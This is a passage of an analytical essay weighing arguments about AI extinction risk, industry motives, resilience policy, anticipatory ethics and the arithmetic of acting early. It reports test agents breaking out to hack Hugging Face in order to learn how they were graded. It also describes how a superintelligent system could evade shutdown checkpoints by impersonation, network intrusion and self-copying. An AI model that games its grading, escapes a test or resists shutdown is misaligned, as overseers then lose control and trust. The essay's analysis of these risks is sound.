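They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, although they accepted that extinction talk could cause some distraction. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that Gebru was answering. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's evidence, some of which is thin, but it doesn't make the paper wrong.

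On investment, they cite a 2024 report's figure of $25.2 billion for generative AI and attribute the increase to ChatGPT. They are probably right, but even if ChatGPT's popularity brought in most of the money, talk of superintelligence could have brought in some more. They show only that this second effect is unproven, not that it is absent. The financial stakes have also grown enormously since then. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts the valuation at which Anthropic sold shares to the public at about $1.5 trillion.

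One reply to the claim that executives dominate the debate is that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement. But a list of signatures is a poor measure of influence, because it leaves out who meets ministers and whose proposals become law. The critics' premise about self-regulation is out of date, and those who still want to use it need to revise it, because by November 2026 Amodei was asking for a law that would let the government block both the training and the release of a dangerous model.

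Their evidence about company messages consists of two stories from 2024. In February, Google's chief executive said that biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini system were "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline for more testing. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained about agreements that stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks. The Google story shows that a company will respond to public embarrassment, but not what it tells legislators. The OpenAI story fits a cynical reading well, since a company could issue vague public warnings about the distant future while keeping its employees quiet about specific problems.

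On legislation, their main example is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Decisions by one governor and one president aren't enough to establish what legislators generally do.

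The step from these effects to distraction assumes that attention is limited. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about one risk can increase concern about others. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving money. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued that people can talk about both extinction and present harms. The experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) are much better evidence about public opinion. Grunewald was writing too early to see most of the effects on research budgets or laws. His figures also don't show whether attention to present harms would have grown more without the extinction debate.

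The reconstruction also misses the strongest part of the argument by Richards and colleagues, which is that time and money are limited and extinction risk is getting too much of both. That claim does not depend on hype, dominant executives or a corporate plan. Someone could reject most of the table and still think the best young researchers are working on the wrong problem.

### Alexander's defence of the founders

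In October 2026 Scott Alexander answered the claim about motive on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that cynics say the companies are advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, or trying to get their competitors banned. He called all these stories "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

First, people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people, and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, said he regretted his life's work. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he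 isn't worried.

Gebru and her co-authors had already questioned how independent academics are, describing those enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". It is hard to see how financial dependence would lead Bengio to regret his career, and not everyone who worries about extinction has such ties. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just hosted a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". They can argue that Sanders is mistaken or is unintentionally helping the companies, but they can hardly argue that he is promoting his own product.

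Alexander also argues that the founders can't have invented the danger to sell their products, because they were discussing it before they had AI companies. In 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei was debating how to deal with superintelligence. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

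There is also some evidence that their colleagues did not see the warnings as good for business. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body to avoid an arms race. He told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. This is one person's memory of an argument he lost, but the exchange would be surprising if OpenAI was using safety as a marketing trick.

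All this makes it very likely that the founders were sincere at the start, but it is weaker evidence about why they say particular things now. Some of Alexander's most convincing examples are people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although that could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. But the cynics are accusing the executives who stayed, who have given up nothing comparable.

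Alexander's last reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda and colleagues similarly say that frightening politicians about AI is likely to produce more regulation now. Kinzinger, who isn't trying to defend anyone, gives an example when he says he thinks two years of frightening predictions helped cause the public backlash against data centres. But this is the weakest of Alexander's three reasons. Businesses sometimes follow bad strategies, and the warnings did not stop investors from valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. A warning can also damage the industry while helping the company that looks most careful.

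### Sincere warnings that pay

Even if Alexander is right that the founders are sincere, their companies may still benefit from talk of extinction. Goble writes, "A real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist." The Dossier, which is very hostile to the people it calls "AI Doomers", says most of them are sincere but still accuses them of wanting to become permanent gatekeepers.

That is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A hypothetical annual safety audit costing $20 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half at a start-up with revenue of $40 million. A rule that covers only the most capable models would spare most start-ups, but it would still burden a newcomer about to catch up with the leaders. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI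 & Society* argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to regulatory capture.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 show why motive is a poor guide to a proposal's merits. He wants companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test it. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Hot Air, a partisan blog, alleges that many of the likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic's founders and investors. Such ties could matter a great deal, but they wouldn't prove that Anthropic would control the results. The government could refuse licences to auditors who take money from the companies they inspect.

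The speed limit would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals. It could still help a company near the front, because rivals who can go no faster than the leader would find it hard to overtake. However, Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. If its rivals did not delay as well, this set Anthropic back, though only slightly for a company of its size.

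Altman wrote in 2015 that, in an ideal world, regulation would slow down the bad guys and "speed up the ...". Anyone who starts an AI company because he thinks the others are careless will probably count his own among the good guys, so he can be tempted to ask for rules that favour it and still have a clear conscience. One test of whether safety is a company's real aim is therefore whether it supports rules that would hurt it more than its rivals, such as strict liability for the harm its products already do.

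## The view that the warnings are sincere but make AI less safe

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept that the people who warn of extinction are sincere. But they think the warnings are wrong and that acting on them would leave everyone less protected. In October 2026 they complained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people assumed those raising the alarm were geniuses and asked only whether they were good or evil ones.

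The newsletter shares its name with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" but expect it to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality along with its benefits. They think people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests, and that this makes a society's existing weaknesses worse. For example, a country that already has poor defences against pandemics is in more danger once AI can help somebody make a pathogen.

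### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system pursues goals its makers never intended, by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled which. A forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation now would do little to improve it.

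The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that speculative risks deserve less attention. Before the new measurements came in, a 2% chance of an impact was as serious as any other 2% chance of the same disaster. Speculative risks differ in that it can be sensible to wait for more information, provided it arrives in time. Astronomers had seven years, but nobody knows whether there would be as much warning of a dangerous superintelligent system.

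Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to suspect that the true risk is very low. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible took the order so literally that it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important powers only after it has done well with less important ones, so a machine that misread its orders badly enough to destroy the world would never receive those powers. A system that only pretended to behave well would be harder to catch, but they regard that as an engineering problem and point out that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

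This argument assumes that a system can't do much harm while people are still testing it. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. No customer had yet trusted them with anything. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to development and testing in their original essay, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

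They think the incidents support them in another way, because people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is reassuring about those agents but weaker evidence about agents in general, because nobody would have noticed one that hid its traces well.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the people they criticise that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person per year, or roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year worldwide. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never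 carried out most of those recommendations. Even after COVID, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed.

They think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because hardly anyone in the field studies how one failure could set off others. Lloyd's, the insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. About five years ago, before recent AI systems existed, Narayanan was teaching his students that a chain of failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He therefore doesn't dismiss Dario Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet. He and Kapoor find the wording somewhat exaggerated but think the possibility deserves study.

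Their remedy is resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb and recover from damage, whatever its source. It differs from the usual proposals mainly in who has to act. Suppose the worry is that a terrorist will use a chatbot to make a pathogen. Alignment relies mostly on the AI company, which trains the model to do what its makers intend, so that it refuses to help. Nonproliferation requires the government to control AI companies by limiting who can have a powerful model, for example by requiring a licence to build one. For resilience, the government would restrict access to dangerous materials and laboratory equipment, which would also stop a terrorist who had learned the method from a website or a stolen model.

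In cybersecurity, resilience means helping software maintainers find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them, including by giving maintainers AI tools. For institutions, it means protecting the free press and fair labour markets, among other things. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments could tax AI companies to fund journalism and require them to negotiate with publishers. Slowing AI development would give people more time to take these measures, but it wouldn't itself fix software or fund journalism.

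Their most concrete example of how fear of superintelligence could make AI less safe is nonproliferation, which restricts who may build powerful models. If only a few companies may build them, many products will depend on the same model, and one flaw will expose them all. In the 2000s, worms written for Microsoft Windows spread very widely because so many computers ran it. Restrictions also stop working once someone leaks a model, and a country that has relied on them may have neglected its other defences. As training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the restrictions.

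They also object to licensing on grounds of legitimacy. A licensing rule limits people's freedom, and they hold that a liberal state should not do this on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for better defences restricts nobody in that way. But governments do restrict people on disputed forecasts when the possible damage is great enough, as they did early in the pandemic, so their principle can't be an absolute rule.

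In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they sort resilience measures into four groups, and they acknowledge that one of them could backfire.

| Kind of measure | Examples | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's institutions | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the ability to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still useful |
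| Direct defences | Early-warning systems, compulsory accident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open release of models, more competition, several regulators | Could make the system harder to control |

By September 2026 they were also asking for clear rules that make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They said the best approach is to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They even described standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase for slowing down.

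The pandemic example creates a problem for their programme, however. Governments had precise warnings and a cheap remedy, with no talk of superintelligence to confuse the issue, and still did very little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this is because voters reward spending on relief rather than preparation. If so, resilience against AI will run into the same obstacle. Someone who wants spending on resilience could reasonably conclude that only a frightening message will produce it, especially as Jacob Coxon's resignation got far more coverage than the hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor sympathise with this reasoning but ask whether more urgent warnings lead to better policy.

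### Small harms that add up

Some damage is so gradual that people get used to it. Chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do, which is speeding up the decline of traditional journalism. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as one of dozens of kinds of institutional decay, and credit the idea of such gradual damage to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could destroy civilisation by two routes. A "decisive" catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. Most writing on AI and existential risk assumes this route, and Toby Ord described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and cyberattacks build up and make one another worse, without any takeover.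 They weaken society's ability to recover until a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The last shock need not be large. Suppose a society can recover from any shock of up to 10 units, and steady damage to its institutions lowers that limit by one unit a year. It would recover from a shock of 6 units in the first year, but not after five years, when the limit is 5. People would probably blame the shock, although the society had survived others like it.

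If Kasirzadeh is right, present harms are part of existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries differed from Timnit Gebru's because hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh could accept that none of those harms threatens humanity alone and still say that enough of them together might. Someone who protects elections from fake videos would then be working on both present harms and existential risk, and part of the dispute over whether one distracts from the other would disappear.

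The early stages of this story are much easier to observe than a superintelligence, but the final stage is just as hypothetical. The harms would have to be severe, weaken society's ability to recover, and lead to a permanent collapse. Even after the Black Death, Europe recovered. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet say how close any country is to one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that gradual harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also put less emphasis than Kasirzadeh on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, and more on the ordinary course of capitalism.

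### Apocalyptic talk and violence

Some critics think the warnings do harm more directly. One claim is that they encouraged the race to build superintelligence that they were meant to prevent, and another is that they encourage violence. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who believe the end is near will accept more risk and support more extreme actions, and that talk of AI doom "may be worsening" political violence against the technology industry.

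Her main example is the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's San Francisco home early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier that year he had published posts about existential risk from AI. He had also reportedly written 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Before the attack he told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race.

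Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to believe that AI would threaten humanity. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of the campaign group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after the lockdown, and PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home.

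These cases make it plausible that belief in extinction can give somebody a motive for violence, but they don't show that public warnings increase violence. Showing that would require comparing people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had not, or finding that attacks rose as warnings spread and that nothing else explained the rise. Abrams does neither. She draws parallels with the Islamic State and with white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society, but both groups had leaders or writers who openly called for killing.

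Some of her own evidence makes the link look weak. She mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be well over 100 million people, almost none of whom attack anyone. Her other example, Ted Kaczynski, carried out bombings for nearly 20 years because he thought industrial society was a disaster, a view he didn't get from AI executives. Within 48 hours of the petrol bomb attack, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and nothing in the reports links them to fear of extinction.

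Transformer offers the climate movement as a counterexample. Activists have warned for decades that climate change could be catastrophic, yet oil executives haven't faced the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. Organised campaigning may even give angry people something better to do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because climate campaigners usually describe a slow disaster with many causes, while people who fear superintelligence can name the few companies they think are about to cause it.

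A speaker's recommendations probably matter more than how frightening the forecast is. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn down" the laboratories. He later said he regretted the language. Organisations can refuse to tolerate such talk and still publish their risk estimates. Abrams herself wants executives to be open about the dangers, and asks only that they be factual. Sticking to facts won't always make them less frightening, since even a calm statement that everyone has a 10% chance of dying is alarming.

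### Whether ordinary precautions are enough

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, defends a version of the view that studying superintelligence is pointless if better security, regulation and public health would also prevent extinction. They have found that new risks usually look a lot like old ones, and that the necessary remedies are closer at hand than either the alarmists or their critics suppose. New risks do usually resemble old ones, but the dispute is about whether superintelligence would be an exception.

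Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning in full and call it the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limitations of people and organisations, such as ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and poor regulation. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. People can therefore reduce the threat by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
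3. They already have good reasons to do that, whatever they think about extinction.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence.

The argument fails at the last step, because a precaution can be worth taking and still not be enough. Suppose the ordinary measures would cut the risk of extinction from 4% to 2%. That is an excellent reason to take them, but the remaining 2% is still a reason to do more. Swoboda and colleagues add that a defender of the argument would have to show why people can't do both kinds of work at once. They also point out that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which frailties matter.

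The first premise is also doubtful, because several groups of researchers, each acting sensibly, could produce results that become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate and combining results carelessly are also human frailties. But if every mistake counts, "reduce human frailty" means little more than "prevent whatever would go wrong", which nobody can act on. To make the advice useful, the defender has to name particular mistakes, and for a superintelligent system this again means working through the scenarios.

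Swoboda and colleagues also argue that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligent system. People normally discover their frailties by making mistakes and correcting them, as engineers do after a bridge collapses. This doesn't help if people can't recover from the first serious mistake.

The argument is partly right. Many serious AI risks come from familiar failings, and people can reduce them without settling any question about superintelligence. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan say of the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they also say that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new research now. That research has to anticipate what agents will be able to do, so even they don't think today's precautions will be enough.

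Defenders of existential-risk reasoning can go further and argue that some safeguards are worth building only if far more capable systems are coming. One would be a reliable way to check a plan that no human can follow. Another would be an international agreement to halt the training of a dangerous model, with inspectors who could detect cheating. If AI remains a normal technology, the first would be largely a waste of money, and the second would concentrate power for no good reason. Preparing for pandemics or repairing software won't produce either safeguard, so deciding whether to build them requires judging how likely far more capable systems are.

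The measures in the last row of the table require the same judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue them cautiously for now and be ready to change course. This works for some measures, since a country with several regulators can merge them later, but not for the open release of a model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Ramez Naam, a technologist who wants as many people as possible to have access to powerful AI, sees the same limit to his own position. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that wide access lets defenders secure their own systems, and that concentrated power is the greatest risk. When an interviewer asked what would change his mind, he said he would have to really believe that a model could pose a material extinction risk by itself. Learning this would make a difference only if it happened before the model was available to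 everyone.

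## The defence of reasoning about systems that do not yet exist

Naam's difficulty, that a warning helps only if it comes before everyone has the model, is one case of a general argument for thinking ahead. Some technologies can do serious damage before anyone has a remedy, so somebody has to look for the ethical problems before people deploy the technology, while designers can still change it. Philosophers call this anticipatory ethics.

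Roache answered Nordmann by arguing that a bad enough outcome deserves preparation even if it is improbable. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes a more limited case. He accepts much of what critics say about bad predictions, and tries to work out when looking ahead is worthwhile and how far ahead people can usefully look.

### Lazar's four conditions

Lazar thinks anticipatory ethics is most useful when the technology is improving rapidly, the gap between a discovery and its widespread use could be short, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence the outcome in advance.

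When he wrote in the spring of 2025, the first condition was already easy to accept. As late as mid-2022, people commonly described AI as a collection of narrow programs, such as ones that could beat anyone at Go but failed if the board changed slightly. Three years later, general-purpose models could write, draw and carry out practical tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second condition because they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly. Lazar replies that much of the world already runs on software that can receive a new model as an update. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their search method from a doctoral project to hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. Some uses will still spread slowly, but he expects others to change almost overnight. Deployment may also be the wrong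 thing to measure, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test.

The third condition proves little by itself. AI could greatly speed up economic growth or make computer networks impossible to defend. But abolishing death would also have enormous consequences, and that didn't make studying it a good use of ethicists' time.

The fourth separates AI from the technologies Nordmann was writing about. An ethicist can advise a government to permit or forbid human cloning, but can't adjust how cloning works to make it serve human values better. Lazar groups nanotechnology with cloning as a field where ethicists had little power to change the result. By contrast, the designers of an AI agent decide what it will refuse to do and when it must ask permission, and what they expect to go wrong affects those decisions.

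Lazar's main example of success is the work to limit discrimination by machine-learning systems, which can reproduce unfair treatment when people use them to make decisions about others. He says the harm has so far been smaller than a reader of the research might have feared. He credits researchers who showed that careless use would produce predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against deploying systems that nobody could fix. He mentions Google's racist labelling of photographs, its early search results for "black girls", and facial recognition less accurate for some groups than others.

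In all three cases, however, companies were already offering the product when researchers exposed the fault. Lazar allows for this by saying that researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early". Early detection works well when the first mistakes are survivable, but a defender of existential-risk reasoning needs an example where people acted before any mistake. The cases also have no comparison group. If the harm was smaller than expected, either the researchers prevented it or they had overestimated it, and Lazar gives no measurement that would show which. This problem affects all successful prevention, including that of an AI catastrophe.

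### How far ahead people can see

Lazar's technological horizon depends on what people know about both today's AI and today's institutions. Someone who imagines a completely new kind of machine can give it any properties, and can influence its design only by stopping AI research. If they also imagine a completely new society, they have to guess how the machine and the society would affect each other.

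Within the horizon, he wants conditional claims about particular features of a technology. For example, suppose AI agents learn to use a computer as well as a competent person does. A few very large platform companies already dominate the digital economy, so agents that greatly extend what their owners can do would probably concentrate power further. This is a claim about a pressure that engineers and legislators could counteract, not a prediction that the platforms will win.

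Lazar thinks that much of the theory of AI existential risk fails this standard because it is deterministic: it infers what a technology will do to the world from the technology's own properties. He says some people in the field believe they can know that, barring some profound discovery, superintelligent AI will end human life, without knowing anything about the world it arrives in. Similar predictions have done badly. Writers expected recommendation algorithms to trap everyone in echo chambers, but the effects were more complicated. They also expected targeted advertising to turn people into puppets, but the effects were modest, if there were any.

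The criticism fairly applies to someone who argues from a machine's goals and intelligence alone that everyone will die. It doesn't apply to Carlsmith, who separately estimated how likely it was that people would have reasons to deploy dangerous systems and that the damage would grow until humanity lost power. A determinist could reply that surroundings matter less as the gap in ability between machines and people grows, just as the choice of room hardly affects a chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner. But this reply assumes that the far more capable machine already exists. Institutions could affect whether anyone builds it, and what people learn from weaker systems first.

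Another way to limit speculation is to look for problems that will arise however a technology develops. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, calls this the generic approach. Early in the development of nuclear power, people knew that every reactor would produce radioactive waste, so they could discuss waste without predicting which designs would succeed. Brey prefers forecasting, because the generic approach misses problems that depend on a particular product. For superintelligence, though, it may be safest to start with generic questions, such as when to trust advice that people can't check, which they will have to decide whatever form the system takes.

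Lazar then asks whether transformative AI lies inside the horizon. He defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. Agents that set their own goals are one example. He admits that predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress would be like predicting what somebody will do with infinite wishes. He also thinks that looking beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, because it seldom leads to specific recommendations and waiting for more evidence is usually better.

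But he concludes that transformative AI is inside the horizon, while accepting that reasonable experts disagree. He sees a significant chance that someone will build it within about a decade. If so, the companies now leading the field will probably build it, its basic design will probably resemble that of today's systems, and the world will be broadly familiar. People could then still use what they learn about current models, and they could influence the relevant companies now. Someone who expects transformative AI to come from an entirely different technology, or to arrive in a very different world, should reject his conclusion.

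Lazar's method holds society roughly constant, but transformative AI would change almost all of it. He acknowledges this tension and says that people should then try to describe the transition step by step instead of imagining a finished future society. That is easier if the date is within ten years, but most of the steps would still be guesses.

His conclusion also gives extinction no special priority. One of his examples is a superintelligent system that does what its makers intend and still damages democracy, because people gradually hand over their decisions to it. He would therefore ask any company that plans to build superintelligence how the public will control it. A critic who cares mainly about corporate power would also be doing anticipatory ethics by asking that question.

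### What an early start is worth

Even if people can reason sensibly about a future system, they might do better to spend their money on something else. The argument from lead time, the time needed to prepare before a danger arrives, gives the conditions under which they should spend it on preparing instead. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss of 1,000. Acting now would prevent 50% of the loss, and acting late would prevent 10%, because some safeguards take years to develop. Acting now costs 5 more than acting late. The expected benefit of acting now instead of late is

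*p* × 1,000 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 400*p*.

| Probability of the disaster | Expected loss with no action | Prevented by acting late | Prevented by acting now | Gain from acting now | Worth the extra cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 | No |
| 1.25% | 12.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 5 | Breaks even |
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 50 | 40 | Yes |

If the chance of disaster is 2%, acting early is the right choice even though the disaster probably won't happen. In 98 cases out of 100, the extra money will look wasted afterwards, like a year's fire insurance on a house that didn't burn. People can therefore prepare for a possible future without treating it as a fact. But not every possibility justifies early action, since at 1% it is better to wait.

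The result depends just as much on how well late action works. If acting late prevented 40% of the loss instead of 10%, the gain from acting now would be only 100*p*, and acting now would be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 5%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about what to do, because one of them expects late action to work better than the other does.

Slowing the technology down also provides lead time. Dario Amodei gave this reason for his proposals in September 2026, saying he wanted to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Noahpinion quotes the passage in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

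### Where the calculation fails

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows *p*. According to Noahpinion, the median researcher in a large survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% to 10%, depending on the wording, while the average was between 15% and 20%. These are opinions, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares such estimates to a late-night argument in a dormitory. It adds that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to start. That is a good reason to distrust a computer scientist's estimate of how easily a pathogen could spread.

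The calculation works even with rough estimates, because people only need to know which side of the threshold they are on. In the example, someone who says 5% and someone who says 20% should both act now. But if honest estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the answer depends on whom one believes, and more arithmetic won't help. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says that the real counter-argument concerns how the AI industry frames the debate, not probabilities. Changing the frame might well change which dangers people discuss, but a government would still have to decide how much to spend on extinction risk.

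People also know very little about the 50%, the share of the loss that early work would prevent, because nobody has a record of successes and failures with superintelligence. Critics mostly attack the probability of doom, but they could weaken the argument at least as much by asking for evidence that the proposed remedies work.

Tiny probabilities cause a different problem when the possible loss is enormous. If the disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening but would cause a loss of 1,000 trillion, acting now still gains 400,000 for a cost of 5. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs anything they could lose by believing. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which is greater than the expected loss from any ordinary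 problem.

That is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad. The method then can't be used to choose between actions, because almost any action, including doing nothing, has some tiny chance of leading to extinction or preventing it. Anyone can justify a favourite project this way.

The comparison to Pascal is a poor objection to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%. Most people would refuse an operation they didn't need if it carried a 10% chance of death, and nobody would compare them to Pascal. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most AI researchers must regard extinction as very unlikely, since they weren't calling for an end to AI research or for bombing data centres. But a person can think a danger is serious and still oppose bombing because it would kill people, start a war and probably fail.

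A safeguard can also make things worse. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, gives an example from outside AI in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that panic about suitcase nuclear bombs and home-made bioweapons pressured governments to be seen doing something, which encouraged them to collect people's phone records, and that this did little for security.

Suppose early action has a one in four chance of backfiring and increasing the loss by half instead of preventing half of it. On average it then prevents only 25% of the loss, and at *p* = 2% the gain over acting late falls from 8 to 3, which is less than the cost. If the chance of backfiring is above 40%, early action does worse than late action at every value of *p*, and a higher probability of disaster weakens the case for acting early. People who are very worried about AI therefore have more reason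 than anyone else to check that their remedy won't backfire, especially if the remedy is to build the dangerous system first.

### Waiting for a checkpoint

Many critics think acting late would work well enough. Pinker, for example, says that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful doomsday computer that can't be switched off, and that the way to deal with the threat is "Don't build one". He adds that without human help, a superintelligent system would be a brain in a vat, unable to make its own chips or supply its own electricity. He also finds it absurd that engineers clever enough to build such a system would put it in charge of everything without testing it.

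Richards and colleagues develop this into a series of checkpoints at which people could notice the danger and intervene. The long process of automating the economy would provide several, and they note that robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Somebody would also have to give a machine control of suitable weapons before it could kill large numbers of people. They describe these steps as red flags that would show when a hypothetical risk had become pressing. To guard against a machine manipulating people into helping it, they recommend the sort of training and software that already protects people from fraudulent emails.

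Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints: building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons, and being able to switch it off. They place the first before a superintelligent system exists and the other four after.

They consider the later four weak. A superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, or break into military networks without anybody granting it access. By the time people wanted to switch it off, it might have copied itself to many places, or become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause a disaster of its own. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the machines killing them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of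 malicious people.

This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeds humans at planning and persuasion will be better than they are at getting round obstacles, but it may not be able to get round all of them. A chip factory takes time to build even when the money is available, and a system that needs five years of human cooperation can be caught at any point in those years. Swoboda and colleagues do show that nobody should rely on these checkpoints without first studying how a very capable system might defeat them, and critics who recommend waiting usually regard that study as a waste of time.

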